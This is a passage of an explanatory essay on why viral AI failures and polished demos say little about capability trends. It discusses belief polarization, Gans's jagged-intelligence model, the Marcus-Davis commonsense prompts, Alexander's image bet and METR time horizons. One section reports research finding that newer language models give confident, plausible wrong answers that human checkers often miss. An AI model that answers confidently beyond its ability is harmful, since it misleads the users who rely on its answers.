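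Manoli and colleagues think that people see AIs as an outgroup whose members are much alike. But the second study changed several things at once. "All humans" also includes the participant and everyone they have ever met, so one bad assistant could hardly change their opinion of the group. Some generalising between AIs is also more reasonable than between people, because two chatbots with different names may run on the same model. Sabotage is also very different from miscounting letters. Manoli and colleagues describe 13 experiments by Longoni and colleagues that are closer to viral failures. More than 3,000 people read about wrong decisions in government welfare programmes, and an AI's mistake lowered opinions of other AIs more than a human official's mistake lowered opinions of other officials.

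This habit is probably a large part of why some AI failures spread so widely. Viewers who drew conclusions about AI as a whole from the "December" clip did the same as the participants in these experiments.

### When the two camps see the same example

Enthusiasts and sceptics already have opinions when they see an example. Biswas and colleagues found that people generally more inclined to trust automation rated the assistant higher before seeing it do anything. Psychologists have long asked how people with very different initial opinions respond to the same evidence.

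Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, recruited 48 students, 24 who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each study and replies to the criticisms. One study compared murder rates in the same states before and after they introduced the penalty, and the other compared neighbouring states with and without it. Half of the students read that the before-and-after study found deterrence, and the other half read that the neighbouring-states study did.

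Students on both sides rated the study that agreed with them as better conducted and more convincing, and found faults in the other. This is biased assimilation, the tendency to accept welcome evidence at face value and examine unwelcome evidence critically. The students also reported that reading the mixed evidence had strengthened their original views, but this finding is weaker because it relies on their own account of how their opinions had changed.

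Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue in *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational* that careful reasoners can behave as the students did, although the students were usually considered irrational. Surprising evidence may mean that a person's view is wrong or that the evidence is flawed, and someone with good reasons for their view should give more weight to the second possibility.

Two people can disagree about the quality of the same evidence without either making a mistake, because they started with different beliefs. Suppose an enthusiast thinks there is a 5% chance that the current ChatGPT usually miscounts letters, while a sceptic puts the chance at 80%. Both think that one in five screenshots of ChatGPT answering a letter-counting question is misleading, because somebody forged it or used an old model, and that a misleading one always shows an error. They also agree that a genuine screenshot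 shows an error 90% of the time if the model usually miscounts and 2% of the time if it doesn't. After seeing a screenshot with an error, the enthusiast should think there is an 80% chance that it is misleading, and the sceptic only a 26% chance.

But the enthusiast should also update. The enthusiast's estimate of the chance that the model usually miscounts should rise from 5% to 18%, and the sceptic's from 80% to 94%. An enthusiast who calls the screenshot misleading and stays at 5% is using that doubt to ignore the evidence.

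Jern and colleagues show that two people can rationally change their beliefs in opposite directions after seeing the same evidence, if they also disagree about something else that affects the evidence. For example, after seeing the same mediocre demo, one person may think better of the system and another may think worse of it, if they disagree about how many attempts the company made.

People often argue over AI examples by explaining why a particular one doesn't count, and many of these explanations are true. Someone who has watched a paid agent finish a difficult program, like the members of Karpathy's second group, can fairly answer a clip of a voice assistant failing with "that was the free model". Someone who has seen how Google made its Gemini video can fairly answer a demo with "that was hand-picked". But each explanation applies to both failures and successes, and people go wrong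 when they use it only against the examples they dislike.

| Explanation | A failure it weakens | A success it weakens |
|---|---|---|
| "That isn't the model that matters" | Husk's "seventeen" clip came from GPT-Live, not GPT-6 | The unit distance proof came from a model that the public couldn't use |
| "Somebody picked it out" | Few people post the AI Overviews that are correct | Epoch's record includes 172 failed attempts at 56 problems |
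| "It was the prompt" | Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question right once it had a framework to follow | Barreto worded prompts so that an unsolved problem would look easier |

Sarkar rejects defences of AI that blame the user for a wrong answer. These defences are one-sided when enthusiasts never ask how much the user contributed to a right answer. Sceptics are one-sided in the opposite direction when they attribute every success to memorised text and every failure to a lack of understanding.

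None of the AI experiments described here set out to compare how committed enthusiasts and sceptics judge the same example, so the strength of biased assimilation in these arguments remains uncertain. *Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) repeated the students' exercise and suggests a remedy. Telling participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible made little difference, but having them ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced the bias considerably. Someone who dismisses an AI failure because "that was the free model" could likewise ask whether they would have mentioned this if the free model had produced a proof.

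## Why examples of either kind say little about trends

Enthusiasts and sceptics also use single examples to argue about where AI is heading. Someone who laughs at Husk's "seventeen" clip may conclude that progress has stalled, and someone who reads about a newly disproved conjecture may expect the rest of mathematics to follow soon. Both are guesses about a rate of change, but each example shows at most how capable one model was on one date.

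Estimating a trend requires at least two measurements of the same thing. Suppose one model attempts a task and its successor attempts it a year later. A posted failure from each model shows only that both success rates were below 100%, which is compatible with a rise from 10% to 99% or a fall from 99% to 10%. Similarly, a success from each model shows only that both rates were above zero.

### Steady failures from an improving model

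Viral failures can keep coming at the same pace while a model gets much better. Suppose people ask a chatbot 1 billion questions in a month and it gets 0.3% of them wrong, or 3 million. A year later they ask 3 billion questions in a month and it gets 0.1% wrong, which is again 3 million. Each question is now a third as likely to get a wrong answer, but someone looking for a funny mistake has just as many to choose from. If people had asked 4 billion questions, errors would have risen to 4 million.

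The number of errors grows whenever use grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, the error rate fell from 15% to 9% in four months. If those rates applied to all searches, a two-thirds increase in the number of Overviews would have kept the number of errors the same.

The number of AI errors could fall without the public noticing. Perhaps a few dozen failures become famous each year, and that many could come from 30,000 errors as easily as from 3 million. A year with fewer famous failures may also mean only that people have lost interest in sharing them.

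### From a first success to a dependable one

Demos mislead about timing in the opposite direction, because a system can succeed once long before it is dependable. A developer who attempts a task 1,000 times is more likely than not to get at least one success if the system's success rate is about 0.07%, whereas a customer may need it to be right 95% of the time.

How long the customer has to wait depends on the rate of improvement. If the odds of success (the ratio of successes to failures) double every four months, going from a 0.07% success rate to 95% takes nearly 15 doublings, or almost five years. If the odds double every month, it takes about 15 months. The developer's first demo would look the same in both cases. Astra's proof of Erdős problem 548, which it found in one of three attempts, likewise doesn't show when a model will solve similar problems every time.

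### Why gaps survive as models improve

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) offers a simple account of how a model's average performance can improve while surprising failures persist. Gans places all possible tasks along a line, with similar tasks close together. The right answer changes along the line like a random walk, so the answers to two tasks tend to differ more the further apart they are.

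The AI knows the right answer at certain points, which are scattered along the line at random. For a task between two known points, it draws a straight line between their answers and reads off an estimate. If the known points are at a and b, the expected squared error of its estimate at x is

σ²(x) = (x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. In the middle of a gap of length 2 it is 0.5, and in the middle of a gap of length 8 it is 2. The average error over a gap is one sixth of the gap's length. The model's ability is jagged because some gaps happen to be much longer than others.

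Gans compares the known points to the pylons of a bridge. Suppose safe spans of 2 metres alternate with dangerous spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 20% of the way on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average weighted by distance walked is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. When the known points are scattered at random, the typical task falls in a gap twice as long as the average gap, and its expected error is also twice what the average gap would suggest.

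Making a model larger or training it on more data adds known points, like adding pylons to a bridge. If the number of pylons doubles, the spans shrink from 2 and 8 metres to 1 and 4 metres. The walker is safer, but still spends 80% of the way on the longer spans, which are still four times as long as the shorter ones. The average error halves, while the relative unevenness stays the same.

This doesn't mean that any particular failure will last. Someone who considers spans of up to 6 metres safe couldn't trust the first bridge but could trust every span of the second. Gans's formulas for randomly scattered points also show how quickly failures by a fixed standard can become rare. If the average gap is 5, about 41% of tasks fall in gaps longer than 10. Doubling the number of known points cuts this to 9%, and doubling the number again cuts it to 0.3%. But out of a billion questions a month,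 3 million would still fall in those long gaps.

Gans's model describes what could happen and isn't based on data from real systems. It assumes that people's tasks are spread evenly along the line. But people probably ask most often about common subjects, which training covers well, so they might see fewer errors than a benchmark of unusual questions suggests. Gans also assumes that a larger model knows everything the smaller one knew, so it never gets worse at any task. Real models can get worse, as GPT-5's successors did on the car wash question.

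In his model, users' experience can also improve when the AI doesn't, because users who learn to recognise the long gaps can avoid them and rely on the same system elsewhere. Their reports of better results would then be evidence about their skill as much as about the technology.

### Retesting the sceptics' lists

The best-documented argument over AI failures and progress concerns prompts that Gary Marcus published in 2020, many of them written with Ernest Davis. In January, Marcus listed simple sentences that GPT-2 had completed absurdly. For example, it completed a prompt about a person who grew up in Mykonos with the claim that they spoke fluent Creole. In August, he and Davis published similar failures from GPT-3, including a completion in which a person died after drinking cranberry juice with a teaspoon of grape juice in it.

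In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, Marcus and Davis (2020) published every test they had kept, judging 71 of the 157 runs successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed. They call these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard, tried them first on a game that ran on GPT-3, and dropped those it handled reasonably, without recording how many. Few people who post failures disclose this much about their tests.

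In June 2022 Scott Alexander ran some of the published failures through a newer version of GPT-3. His *My Bet* reports that it got five to seven of nine GPT-2 failures right, depending on how strictly they are marked, and scored 4.5 out of 6 on the GPT-3 failures. He described a cycle in which a company shows off a new AI, a critic finds trivial tasks it fails, a bigger model does those tasks, and critics find slightly less trivial ones. He accepted that Marcus could be right that these systems lack some essential kind of intelligence, but argued that none of the examples showed this, since the next model usually fixed each one within a year or two.

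Davis noticed that Alexander had retested only prompts the old version got wrong, so he could find improvement but not deterioration. When answers vary between runs, this can make a model appear to improve a lot even if it hasn't changed. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it fails about 50 of them. Asked those 50 again, the same model gets about 25 right, which looks like a rise from 0% to 50%. Random variation can explain only part of Alexander's result, because at least two of his six GPT-3 failures came from runs with the randomness switched off, and the old model would have repeated them.

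Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, ran 80 examples covering nearly the whole set. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, and the failure rate had fallen from 45% to 40%. Bizarre answers were less common and mistakes were subtler, but some answers got worse. Asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

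This comparison is fairer than Alexander's but still weak. With so few examples, a measured gain of five points is compatible with a true change anywhere from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 18. Davis's objection also applies to their own set, which left out prompts that the game handled in 2020 and so couldn't show a decline on those. In 2020 they had also "firmly" discouraged using the set to measure progress in commonsense reasoning, which is roughly what they later did.

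Later models did better on the famous prompts. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, a 2023 forum post, reports that GPT-4 solved 15 problems that GPT-3 had failed. But Davis kept finding new failures. His *Reports on Informal Experiments* lists tests of GPT-4 on maths and science in 2023, ChatGPT on metre and rhyme in 2024, and image generators on the parts of objects in both 2022 and 2024.

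The same subject recurs in that list, which supports a claim Marcus made in his 2022 reply to Alexander. Marcus argued that what matters is whether the general weakness persists, not whether a newer model still fails the exact strings he and Davis had typed. He offered to bet that they could find many failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4. His way of defining a weakness seems reasonable, but people could still find failures in a model whether it fails 30% of the time or 0.3%. To find out whether a weakness is shrinking, one would have to record how many prompts it took to find each failure.

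Davis has come closer than most critics to disclosing how he selected his examples. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), he describes the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure, but not very drastically" and adds that he left out about ten correct answers to one of the stories.

### The image bet

One of the disputes had fixed tasks and a deadline. In June 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 could draw the objects in a prompt but often combined them wrongly, for example by putting the lipstick meant for a fox on an astronaut. Alexander thought a somewhat better language model would solve most such problems. A reader called Vitor thought the problems reflected something fundamental that AI lacked, and the two bet $100 on the question.

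They agreed on five prompts, including one for a stained-glass library scene in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its beak. On 1 June 2025 they would generate ten images for each prompt with the best system available. Alexander would win if at least three prompts each had at least one image correct in every detail. Gwern would judge any disagreement.

Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the scores over the three years:

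| Date | System | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Even with agreed prompts, people scored the same pictures differently. In September 2022 Alexander gave Imagen three out of five and declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected, and professional raters at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, accepted only the cat in a top hat. Alexander accepted their verdict and waited. The December 2024 score is his own, and a forum user who tried Imagen 3 counted four in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. By June 2025 Gwern agreed that Alexander had clearly won.

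Forecasters were too optimistic about the date. The Metaculus prediction page *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% that Surge's head would declare the bet won in 2023, but he didn't. A score of one out of five gave little indication of the speed of progress, though some may have assumed that a system this close to passing would pass soon.

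The winning rule required only one good image in ten. A system that drew a scene correctly 7% of the time would have had about an even chance of passing that prompt, so the rule tested whether a system could do the task at all, not how reliably. Reliable success can come much later than a first success. On the cat prompt, the easiest of the five, Imagen produced at least one correct image in September 2022. By Surge's next assessment, 16 months later in January 2024, nine of ten images were correct, although they came from a different company's model. Alexander reports that GPT-4o exceeded the rule's requirement by getting all five scenes right on the first try.

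Alexander's win still didn't settle whether AI would "master image compositionality", which is what he had said he was betting on. That means building a whole picture correctly from its described parts. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded the bet and agreed that GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2, but objected that success on five published prompts doesn't show mastery. He asked GPT-4o to put five odd characters on a stage, including a dog with five legs and a doctor whose bicycle has no wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in less than an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

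Alexander had already asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven holding a key, and it didn't get the picture quite right.

Marcus is right about mastery, but his new failures are weak evidence against progress because the prompts are harder. If a system draws each unusual feature correctly 80% of the time, it gets all the features right in only 33% of pictures that require five. A critic can always make a steadily improving system fail by adding features, and an enthusiast can keep showing successes by reusing old prompts that have become easy. People could see a trend only if they gave each new system the same difficult prompts.

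Marcus's forecast also can't be scored until someone defines "easy to find." It could mean one failure in ten prompts or one in a thousand, and how easy failures are to find depends on who is looking. Testing five new prompts a month, chosen by a critic and kept secret until the test, would help settle the question more than another search for counterexamples.

### Do developers fix only the famous cases?

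Marcus gives a further reason not to infer much from solved prompts. Once a prompt is public, it may end up in the training data, and developers can have contractors write similar examples. Outsiders can't check, because the companies keep the data secret. Letter counting is a case in point, as ChatGPT got "strawberry" right and still failed on "cranberry".

Such fixes look commercially sensible in Gans's model. A developer can add known points everywhere or put them into the worst gaps, and Gans expects the cheapest gains to come from gaps that people have already seen repeatedly. Filling a famous gap helps anyone whose task falls there, but it makes the famous example useless as a sample of the other gaps.

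Deliberate training on known failures explains less of the progress on Marcus's own prompts. When Alexander retested them in 2022, he also tried a conceptually similar example each time and found no sign that OpenAI had added the originals by hand. A commenter on the GPT-4 post suspected that OpenAI had deliberately trained on the prompts, but another replied that a couple of reworded versions worked just as well. GPT-4o also correctly drew a scene that Marcus made up, of a scientist in a nightclub with a blue frisbee and a red basketball. These checks are small and informal, and Alexander had a bet on the outcome.

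How a prompt got into the training data also matters. Text collected from the web includes critics' articles that quote the wrong answers at length, so accidental exposure may help less than people assume. Deliberate training on similar examples would help more, but if a developer writes enough varied examples to fix a whole family of problems, the distinction between patching and learning starts to disappear.

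If a model has improved on a famous prompt but not on unpublished variants of it, the developer probably patched that prompt. If the model has improved by a similar amount on all of them, the ability has improved. By this test, letter counting looks partly patched, while the old commonsense prompts and simple picture scenes look mostly learnt. A retest that uses only famous prompts will therefore overstate progress in some areas, and it can't show which ones.

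### Larger models and easy questions

*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) compared whole families of models, including the GPT series, as developers made them larger and trained them to follow instructions. It used questions in areas such as addition, anagrams and science, whose difficulty for people could be estimated.

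The title is easy to misread. The newer models gave more correct answers overall, and they did better on questions people find easy than on hard ones. But even on the easy questions, none was accurate enough for users to stop checking its answers.

The models became less reliable mainly because they declined to answer less often. Older models often avoided a question or gave an irrelevant reply, whereas newer ones more often gave a sensible-looking wrong answer, which human checkers frequently missed. Accuracy and errors can therefore rise together. For example, an old model might answer 40 of 100 questions correctly, get 20 wrong and avoid 40, while its successor answers 65 correctly, gets 30 wrong and avoids 5. The successor is clearly more capable, but it gives 50% more wrong answers. Since people rarely share screenshots of a chatbot avoiding a question, viral failures could become more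 common even as models improve.

Zhou and colleagues later published dozens of examples from models too recent for the paper, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models have the same problems: failures on easy questions, confident answers to questions beyond their ability, and sensitivity to wording. The team rightly calls the examples "anecdotal". They show that the problems had not disappeared by late 2024, but unlike the paper, they can't establish whether the problems were growing or shrinking.

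Later evidence is mixed. In 2026, nine models still got the trick questions that look like riddles wrong about half the time. Astra was much more dependable than GPT-5.6 Sol on SRE-Bench, but those tasks are hard for people, so the gain doesn't show whether dependability improved on easy ones.

Morris and colleagues propose tracking unevenness itself by subtracting the previous model's jaggedness index from the new one's:

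ΔJ = J(new) − J(old)

A negative result means the model has become smoother. The result for the two Gemini models is about −0.6, but neither test behind that figure consists of easy everyday questions. Repeating the *Nature* comparison on 2026 models would be more informative.

### What a claim about a trend needs

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has produced the best-known measure of a trend in what they can do. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. It then runs a model on all of them and fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its estimated chance of success is 50%.

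The first four figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the fifth from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), and the last from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
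| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

These numbers support a claim about a trend because they have four things that a clip or a demo lacks.

The first is a fixed set of tasks. METR ran the models on the same suite, and when it expanded the suite in January 2026, it re-estimated the time horizons of earlier models. Otherwise, a longer horizon might mean only that the new tasks were easier.

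Each figure also belongs to a named model with a date, so anyone can calculate a growth rate. That rate depends a good deal on the dates chosen. In the January 2026 table, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.6 times in a year at the slowest of these rates and about 17 times at the fastest.

The third requirement is a stated success rate. METR's first estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a shorter 50% horizon (2 hours 42 minutes) but a slightly longer 80% horizon (32 minutes). Whether Opus 4.5 was a big advance therefore depended on how often the user needed it to succeed. The 80% horizon has grown quickly too, doubling every 4.2 months according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How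 fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026).

Finally, a trend claim needs an uncertainty interval for each figure. METR's 95% interval for that first Opus 4.5 estimate ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A single figure that uncertain can't show whether a model is ahead of the trend or behind it, though a long series can show a steep rise. Modelling choices add further uncertainty. In March 2026 METR published a correction to its modelling, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, so the later values in the January table are somewhat too high.

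METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model usually fails, and its suite has few of those left for the strongest models. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit. It shows that the model's horizon was long in March 2026, but METR's chart can't show whether growth has since sped up or slowed down.

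The time horizon also doesn't show how uneven a model's abilities are. It averages over tasks that mostly involve software and have checkable results, the kind models do best. A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything that takes a person less than 12 hours. It may still fail at something that takes a person a few seconds, such as counting the E's in "seventeen".

A similar measurement would show whether chatbots are getting better at spelling. A tester could choose 200 ordinary words, keep them private, and test each new voice model on the day of its release by asking it to count a letter in each word 20 times. The tester would publish the share of words the model got right at least 19 times out of 20, with an uncertainty interval. After three or four releases, there would be a trend to discuss, and the test would be inexpensive to run.
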